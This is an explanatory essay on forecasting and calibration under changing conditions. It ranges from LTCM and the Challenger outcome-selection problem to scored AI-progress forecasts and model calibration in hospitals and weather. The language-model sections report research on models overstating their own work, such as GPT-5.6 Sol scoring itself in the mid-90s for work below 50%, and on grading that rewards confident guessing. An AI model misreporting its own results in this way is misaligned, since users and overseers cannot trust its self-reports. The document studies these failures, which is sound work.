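Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. It looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices and bet that the prices would converge. The profit on each bet was small, so the fund borrowed enough to hold more than $25 of assets for each dollar of its own. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors rushed into the safest assets. Price gaps widened in many markets at once, and the fund lost 44% of its value in a month. In September, 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

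Taleb, a longstanding critic of the fund's methods, writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that he heard two of its partners call this a "10 sigma" event, a move of ten standard deviations. They meant it as an excuse, but he thinks it counts against their model. The chance of such a day is less than 1 in 10²³ under the bell curve and about 1 in 4,800 under the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. Even someone who had given the heavy-tailed curve only one chance in ten billion should therefore favour it afterwards by nearly three billion to one.

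However, this comparison covers only two of the possible curves. A loss is "10 sigma" relative to an estimate of the standard deviation. If markets had become more than three times as volatile as estimated, the same loss would be a three-sigma event, which would happen about once in three years under a bell curve. A 10-sigma loss shows that the model was wrong, but not whether the error was in the shape of the curve or in the assumption of constant volatility.

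In 2007, several funds that used computer models to trade shares lost large sums within days. Goldman Sachs announced that one of its funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said that Goldman had seen "25-standard deviation moves" on several consecutive days. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses would occur if gains and losses followed a bell curve. A loss of five standard deviations would be expected once in 13,932 years, and a loss of 25 standard deviations about once in 10¹³⁵ years, far longer than the 100,000 years that commentators had suggested at the time.

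Whether heavy tails make a practical difference to the argument depends on how heavy they are. Dowd and colleagues say that they make none, because even a vastly higher probability would still be negligible. But on the same heavy-tailed curve as before, a 25-sigma loss comes about once in 300 years, which would be bad luck but not absurd. If days were independent, two such losses on consecutive days would still be expected only once in about 20 million years, so independence is the more important assumption to give up.

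Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who reconstructed the episode, suggested that the losses came together because many funds had bought and sold the same shares, so when one had to sell quickly, it moved prices against the others, which then had to sell too. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous to Your Wealth!* (2010) describes their finding that managers who cut their positions between 7 and 9 August made their losses permanent, because the strategy rebounded sharply on 10 August. Long-Term Capital Management also had many imitators. In both cases, the failed assumption was partly that other investors would not all need to sell the same things at once. Price records from years when fewer funds used these strategies could hardly have tested that assumption.

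### The forecaster's dilemma

People study Challenger and Long-Term Capital Management because they ended in disaster. Outcome selection means judging forecasts only on events chosen because of how they turned out, and it can make a well-calibrated forecaster look incompetent. Suppose she gives a 10% chance of flooding on each of 100 days, and floods come on ten of them. An alarmist gives 90% every day. On the ten flood days alone, her Brier score is 0.81 and his is 0.01, where lower is better. Over all 100 days, she scores 0.09 and he scores 0.73.

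Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that the same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution. Each outcome was the sum of a part that an ideal forecaster could see in advance (variance 1/3) and a part that nobody could see (variance 2/3). The ideal forecaster predicted the visible part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every ideal forecast.

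| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist comes closer than the ideal forecaster on the highest outcomes because the invisible part was usually large too in those cases. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Yet no forecaster could have done better than the ideal one with the information available. If we sort the cases by forecast instead of by outcome, the ideal forecaster's bias disappears. When the ideal forecast is 1, the outcomes average 1, and the extremist's forecasts are clearly exaggerated.

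Even people who keep every case can misjudge forecasts if they sort the cases by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday, where the managers want to know whether the forecast was good. If they sort all their days by sales, an honest forecast will look too low on the busiest days and too high on the quietest. A forecaster who expects questions only after a disaster has a reason to exaggerate, since nobody will check her warnings if nothing happens.

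After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. In 2015, Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists but upheld the official's conviction, with a sentence of two years. Lerch and colleagues also mention the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. One correct warning is weak evidence of skill if we don't know how many other warnings they gave.

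It is still possible to pay special attention to extremes. One way is to ask for a full probability distribution and score it with

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it is and 0 if not. This adds up Brier scores for every threshold z, and the weight w(z) can be larger for the thresholds that matter most, such as the height of a flood wall. Ordinary days count as well, so a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of a flood loses points whenever the river stays low.

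The managers' comparison of O-ring damage before the Challenger launch was also a case of outcome selection, because they left out the flights with no damage. Historians of disasters can easily leave out launches that went ahead over an engineer's objections and returned safely, so we cannot learn from the Challenger story how often such objections are right. Over its full history, the shuttle programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. That rate is somewhat higher than the engineers' estimate and about 1,500 times the managers'.

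But nobody could have learned what to repair from a count of two losses. Columbia, the second shuttle lost, broke up in 2003 because foam had damaged its wing, a fault unrelated to the cold rubber seals on Challenger. The case histories identify the part that failed and the reasoning that led people to miss the danger. An engineer can use this to look for the same weakness elsewhere, even without knowing how common it is.

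### Scored forecasts of AI progress

To find out how often forecasters are wrong, and in which direction, we need predictions that people wrote down in advance and kept regardless of the outcome. Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence are a good test because many people predicted the same measurable quantities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened.

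By his account, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
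| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
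| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The most dramatic error was on mathematics. The more than 1,000 researchers in that survey, held in December 2024, predicted an event almost three decades too late when it was less than two years away. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

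Superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitics, where betting on the status quo is often wise. Choosing them to answer questions about AI because of that record assumes that the same habits work in a field that changes much faster. A meta-inductivist who gave them most of the weight at first would have had to learn from the superforecasters' mistakes that this assumption was wrong.

Todd scored several forecasts for the end of 2026 in October of that year, which makes underestimates look more common than they are. If AI has already passed the forecast level, we know the forecast was too low, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. His own estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies was still open, and he thought it might prove too optimistic. Early scoring can't explain the size of the misses on mathematics, though, or on programming, where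 the 2025 result was already more than twice the forecast for 2026.

The misses were also correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and many of his forecasts were halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so several forecasts were too low for the same reason. Forecasting the midpoint may have been sensible at the time, but a wide distribution with probability on both trends would have expressed the doubt better.

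Forecasters did better in other scored records. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored survey forecasts of AI results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the true figure was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were also close, but the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a much older survey, in which 352 AI scientists forecast 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of the pace of progress "just right". So forecasters have not always underestimated progress, and adding a fixed correction to their next forecasts would again assume that conditions are stable.

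How accurate forecasts look also depends on the questions chosen. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or GDP by now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Those based on standard tests were 33 times the figure OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. Figures from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, were more than 100 times as long. Yet Todd counts that scenario among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Naam and Todd can both be right, because test tasks are tidier and easier to score than real research, so a forecaster who predicts test scores well may still be badly wrong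 about what those scores mean for a laboratory.

### When a steady trend speeds up

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that had been almost flat for years and then began to change quickly. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The model's loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every token in a text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

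OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. If a model typically gave the right token a 50% chance, a year at the old rate would raise this to about 51%, and a year at the new rate to 58%.

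Standard scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models for how loss falls as computing power increases, would suggest a slowdown instead. If each tenfold increase in computing power removes 10% of the loss that a better model could avoid, that part of the loss falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, and each improvement is smaller than the last. Steady growth in computing power should therefore produce a curve that gradually flattens.

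The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the early progress unless corrected for. The old trend would then look too flat and the ratio too high. However, a change made in 2024 could not cause a fall in 2026.

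The break may also reflect changes at OpenAI more than in AI generally. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a huge leap to GPT-6.2. Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offer a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then. This supports gw's explanation for some of the break, though perhaps not all.

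Broader measures of ability show no matching break in 2026, but progress on them had sped up earlier, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. Following only the loss or only the broader measures would therefore have missed one of the two accelerations.

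A trend can break without a disaster like Challenger's. Here the assumption of stability failed because a technology improved faster than before. Someone who extended the old line at the start of 2026 would have expected loss to fall by about 0.02 over the year. At the new rate, it falls that far in less than two months. Extending the new line is no safer. If gw is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research, whereas Mowshowitz expects it to keep accelerating. Both views fit the figures since February, so we cannot tell from those figures alone which is right about 2027.

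## Controlled tests of learned models under changed conditions

In a controlled test, researchers train a model under one set of conditions, change one thing, and then measure accuracy and calibration separately. Because they make the change themselves, they know what changed, unlike the outsiders who could only argue about why OpenAI's loss figures changed direction in 2026. Suppose blurring some photographs lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%. If its confidence also falls to 60%, users can see that they should trust the model less, but they get no warning if its confidence stays at 90%.

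The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If a model is 95% confident in half of its answers and gets 85% of those right, and is 60% confident in the rest and gets 60% right, its expected calibration error is five percentage points.

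A model may score lower on new data because conditions have changed or because the new cases are harder. To separate these causes, *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real use, compares two models where it has enough data. One is trained only on old data and the other on a mixture of old and new, and both are tested on the same new data. On satellite images taken several years after the old training images, accuracy in the worst region was 32.3% for the first model and 48.6% for the second, so the change lowered accuracy by about 16 points.

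### The first large tests

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure, with the same source, similar upload dates and the same instructions for labellers. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a drop equal to about five years of progress. Chance in the selection of the 10,000 new photographs could explain only about one point of it.

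Years of tuning on the old test set could also have caused the drop in accuracy. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues recovered almost the original accuracy when they kept only the easiest new photographs, so the likely cause was a small difference in how people had selected photographs for the two test sets.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) also measured calibration. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. One remedy they tried, temperature scaling, divides a model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Researchers choose the constant that gives the best calibration on undistorted images. Across the distorted ImageNet images, the median calibration error was 10.2 points without any remedy,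 7.2 with temperature scaling and 3.2 for an ensemble of ten networks. On heavily distorted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the ensembles' calibration error still exceeded 11 points for a quarter of the distortions.

Shifts that arise in real use can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *WILDS*, a model for detecting tumours in tissue samples was right 93.2% of the time at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% of the time at a new one, where staff stained and scanned the samples differently. Three training methods meant to make models more robust helped little or not at all on nine of the ten datasets. However, *WILDS* left out datasets on which accuracy hardly fell. Because of this outcome selection, its results show that real shifts can do serious harm but cannot be used to estimate how much harm they usually do.

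### When accuracy before a change predicts accuracy after it

Recht and colleagues found that the models kept nearly the same ranking on the new photographs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in more than 3,000 models. After rescaling the percentages, they found that accuracy on the old data explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs and 98.4% on the satellite images. In cases like these, a developer who improves a model on familiar data can expect it to improve on the new data too.

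The tumour images were an exception. Among models that were right 95% of the time at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is chance level. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship between old and new accuracy can even reverse when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain irrelevant features. A model can use those features to memorize the wrong labels, which makes it less accurate when conditions change. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting how well a model will do after a shift, and found that they fail when a feature is strongly but misleadingly correlated with the right answer. The link between old and new accuracy therefore holds only in some conditions, and a hospital that relies on it for a new scanner is making another inductive inference.

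Calibration has improved in newer image models, though not in all of them. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that larger models and some newer designs kept their calibration better under shift. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), recent models were underconfident on ordinary images, and their calibration error fell as the images got worse. This may be partly luck, because a model that states 70% when it is right 80% of the time will look perfectly calibrated if blurring lowers its accuracy to 70% without affecting its confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested recent models on satellite images with simulated cloud, and one had a calibration error of 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after it. The researchers had chosen the scaling constant on clear images, which contain no information about cloud.

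### How well language models judge their own answers

A language model's stated confidence is the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is. Its internal confidence is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or an estimate that researchers extract from its internal activity.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models about 6,300 questions from six sets, following a preregistered plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. In one set, LifeEval, the model guesses when a person of a given age and sex will die, and states the chance that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. The models were overconfident on the one-year questions, where they stated 34.2% on average and the true figure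 was 9.6%, but underconfident on the easy questions. People show the same pattern, probably because confidence changes too little with difficulty.

This is a reason to expect overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, which tend to be harder. But reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models. Over all the LifeEval questions, reasoning models stated a confidence of 53.5% when the true figure was 54.2%, while ordinary chat models stated 66.5% when it was 52.8%.

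A more direct test uses questions that a model cannot have seen. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score of the 15 models, 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. On the unanswerable questions, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, perhaps because the wrong options were easy to spot.

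*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models on questions while changing only whether the evidence was clean or buried. With clean evidence, Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on 89% of 123 answers, and its stated confidence averaged 92%. With buried evidence, it was right on 81% of 118 answers, and its stated confidence averaged 88%. Accuracy fell by nine points and confidence by less than four, the same pattern Ovadia and colleagues found in image models, but with so few answers the difference could be chance. Overconfidence is much clearer in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.

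A model's calibration on one set of questions may be a poor guide to its calibration on another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether texts contained false or unsupported statements. GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 16 points. Among the specialized models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%.

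The same uncertainty affects agents that assess their own work. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs and overestimated their scores on hidden tests by 20 points on average. In a separate experiment with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by at least ten points. Lowering Opus 5's estimates to correct for Opus 4.8's overconfidence would have made them less accurate.

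Models often contain better information about their accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity gave well-calibrated estimates of whether its answer was right, while its stated confidence depended on an almost unrelated pattern of activity. Adjusting that pattern to match the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and that their internal probabilities are a better guide to their accuracy.

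### What further training does to calibration

Pretraining should produce good calibration, because the loss it minimizes is a proper scoring rule. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining but become less so when developers train them to follow instructions and please users. These later models are also more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the same answer is presented as the user's.

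Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. It usually gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model was confident or guessing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that all the models it tested had calibration errors above 30 points on mathematics, and that this training made their overconfidence worse.

Training methods usually differ in their data as well, so *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) held the data fixed. It started with Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained three copies on the same tasks, each with a different method. Only the copy that learned by imitating correct answers regained good calibration. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only by raising accuracy. Training on pairs of better and worse answers did not restore calibration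 either. This is good evidence that the training method affects calibration, though it comes from one small model.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that in models trained by a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another, confidence late in the reasoning became a misleading guide to whether the answer was right. Excluding that late stage when deciding where to stop reasoning improved accuracy by up to 4.3 points.

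Developers can train models for calibration directly, but the benefit has to carry over to other subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The models' calibration also improved on graduate-level science questions and on trivia, though clear errors remained. *CALIBER* treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a more extreme shift and interprets those results separately.

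### Does grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two causes, the first of which is statistical. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned it cannot work it out. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate.

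The second cause is grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest scores 60. If it guessed on the other 40 instead and got ten right, it would score 70, so developers who optimize for the test will prefer a model that guesses.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

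p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% likely to be right.

This explains why models answer when they should decline, but it doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.6 Sol states 98% confidence. Ordinary grading ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess and state 25% without losing points. Such grading doesn't reward calibration, but it doesn't reward overconfidence either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that training improves what developers measure, and that they mostly don't measure calibration.

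About 3% of the Beam model's reinforcement learning trained it to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that confident errors fell as training progressed, while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed about the same. This shows that a different reward can reduce guessing. Showing that ordinary grading causes guessing would require training two otherwise identical models, one under ordinary grading and the other under the changed reward.

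Telling a model about a penalty, without retraining it, works less well. *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) asked models to speed up computer code, some of which they should have left alone. Without a penalty, they always changed the code. With a stated penalty and a 90% confidence threshold, they correctly declined 44.4% of the time and never declined when an improvement was possible. Claude and GPT models declined 53% of the time and Gemini models 27%.

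Scores have also improved since a widely used test began to penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience consists of difficult factual questions, and its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version released in October 2026. The change in grading may have contributed to the improvement, but the models also have more factual knowledge.

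Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answers 22% of the questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers 10%. Of the questions it does not get right, it answers about 69% wrongly, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Guessing this often can be reasonable, because a guess raises the expected net score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

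### What counts as new to a model

The experimenter chooses the shift in all these tests. Ovadia and colleagues could measure the effect of blur because they knew how to blur an image, and their results don't show what will happen under a change nobody thought to simulate.

Very large training sets also make it hard to know whether a test involves any change. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) searched three public training sets for close matches to the images in three popular tests. In the worst case, 84% of a test's images had a close match. Developers often train on far more data than this and do not publish it, so the true overlap could be higher.

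CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, recognized objects in sketches and paintings unusually well, which looked like robustness to a new style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) concluded from controlled training runs that this success was largely due to sketches and paintings in the training data. *Feature contamination* (2024) cites an experiment that seems to show the opposite, in which CLIP kept much of its robustness after researchers removed training images similar to the test images. Both results can be right, because removing the images most similar to a test sketch of a dog still leaves many other sketches from which a model can learn the style.

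### The argument from scale

If models fail on inputs unlike their training data, developers could collect so much data that few such inputs remain. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) sets out the argument that random samples from the distribution we care about cover more of it as their number grows, but objects that beyond some point, extra data adds less and less variety. The argument also assumes that the samples come from the conditions in which people will use the model, which may not hold under a distribution shift.

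More training data often helps under changed conditions. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) found that as training data grew, translation errors fell at about the same rate on unfamiliar kinds of text as on familiar ones. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that more data improved results under changed conditions for most of the models and tasks it tested, but that making the models larger helped much less than it did on familiar data. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a larger model did better on satellite images and online comments under new conditions, but worse on tumours at a new hospital.

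More training data can be useless or harmful when the new cases really are different. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) removed every material containing a particular chemical element from the training data and then tested models on those materials. Many of these tests were easy because the removed materials resembled others that remained. Fluorine was an exception, and increasing the training set from 100 materials to 100,000 made predictions for fluorine compounds worse.

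Scale also does not ensure that a model will recognize unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 54 image models and found that even the largest, trained on images from across the internet, could not avoid an error rate of over 5% in telling familiar kinds of image from similar but unfamiliar ones.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested the argument with simple arithmetic. Its models saw examples of a linear relationship and had to predict the next value. One model trained on numbers between −1 and 1, and another on numbers between −5 and 5. The table shows the average squared error as the test numbers grew.

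| Scale of test numbers | Trained on −1 to 1 | Trained on −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 1.61 |

Training on the wider range made the model fail at larger numbers instead, and made it less accurate on small ones. A third model, trained on numbers from −100 to 100, made large errors even within that range, though the researchers think this may be because it was difficult to train.

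Developers can train a model on a wider range of numbers, but not on data from the future. No medical record from 2018 describes a patient with Covid-19. Records of earlier epidemics might still help a model if the new disease resembles the old ones, but doctors cannot begin to check whether it does until they have patients with it.

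## Deployed systems in hospitals and weather forecasting

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They checked its scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the septic patient the higher score 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model triggered an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The stays predate Covid-19, so the pandemic, which later led the hospital to switch the alerts off, cannot explain the model's poor results.

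The 63% figure may overstate how well the model predicts sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model did much better when scores from the whole hospital stay were counted, but little better than chance when the scores were limited to those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The likely reason is that some of the model's inputs reflect what doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the model was partly predicting a diagnosis that doctors had already begun to make.

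### Clinical models after deployment

A model that works well at first can get worse as patients, tests and treatments change, a problem researchers call drift. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, 2025) examined drift in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. They found harmful shifts between hospital types and admission routes, and when laboratory tests changed. During the pandemic, retraining the model whenever a monitor detected drift improved its predictions.

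The monitor did not need data on which patients had died, so it could give a warning before the outcomes were known, but it could miss concept shift. The study also used old records, from patients whose doctors had not seen the model's predictions. Once doctors see and act on the predictions, drift becomes harder to measure.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Suppose the fever model correctly gives each of 200 feverish patients a 40% chance of developing sepsis. Doctors respond by giving all of them early antibiotics, which prevent half of the cases. Only 40 patients develop sepsis instead of 80, and the model now looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, although it was right about what would have happened without the antibiotics.

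If the hospital retrains the model on these patients, the new forecast will be 20%. If doctors treat only patients whose forecast risk is above 30%, they will stop giving the antibiotics, and the rate will go back up to 40%. The next retraining will restore the original forecast, and the cycle will repeat. No single forecast can be accurate under this rule, because any forecast above 30% leads to a rate of 20% and any lower forecast leads to 40%.

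In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate what happens when models are retrained on data that their own use has altered. They set the models to catch 90% of at-risk patients. After one round of retraining, specificity, the share of other patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%.

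Acting on a forecast can also make a harmful model look good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, discuss cancer patients whose fast-growing tumours give them a poor outlook but also respond best to radiotherapy. Suppose that, with radiotherapy, 40% of these patients and 70% of those with slower-growing tumours survive a year. If doctors see the 40% forecast and decide treatment is not worthwhile, survival in the first group might fall to 20%. The gap between the groups would grow from 30 points to 50, so the model would separate survivors from non-survivors better, even though more patients would have died because doctors used it to withhold radiotherapy.

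A hospital can therefore learn little from accuracy alone about whether a model in use is still right or is helping patients. It could hide the forecasts from doctors for a random group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. Outcomes in the group with hidden forecasts would show how accurate the forecasts are under ordinary care, and the difference between the groups would show whether the forecasts help. But few hospitals would be comfortable withholding a warning they trusted.

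### Removing the strongest cyclones

Forecasting a storm does not change it, so weather is a simpler test of how learned models handle new conditions. For decades, forecasters have computed the weather from the equations of atmospheric motion. Since 2022 they have also had AI models, most trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. These AI models learn to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, and repeat the step to forecast further ahead.

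Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, report that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution forecast (HRES), on 90% of 1,380 measures. But these measures average over all days, most of which have ordinary weather.

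Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about violent storms from weaker ones. They trained the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, then trained it again without tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. Since stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, they dropped every snapshot in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained models with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept.

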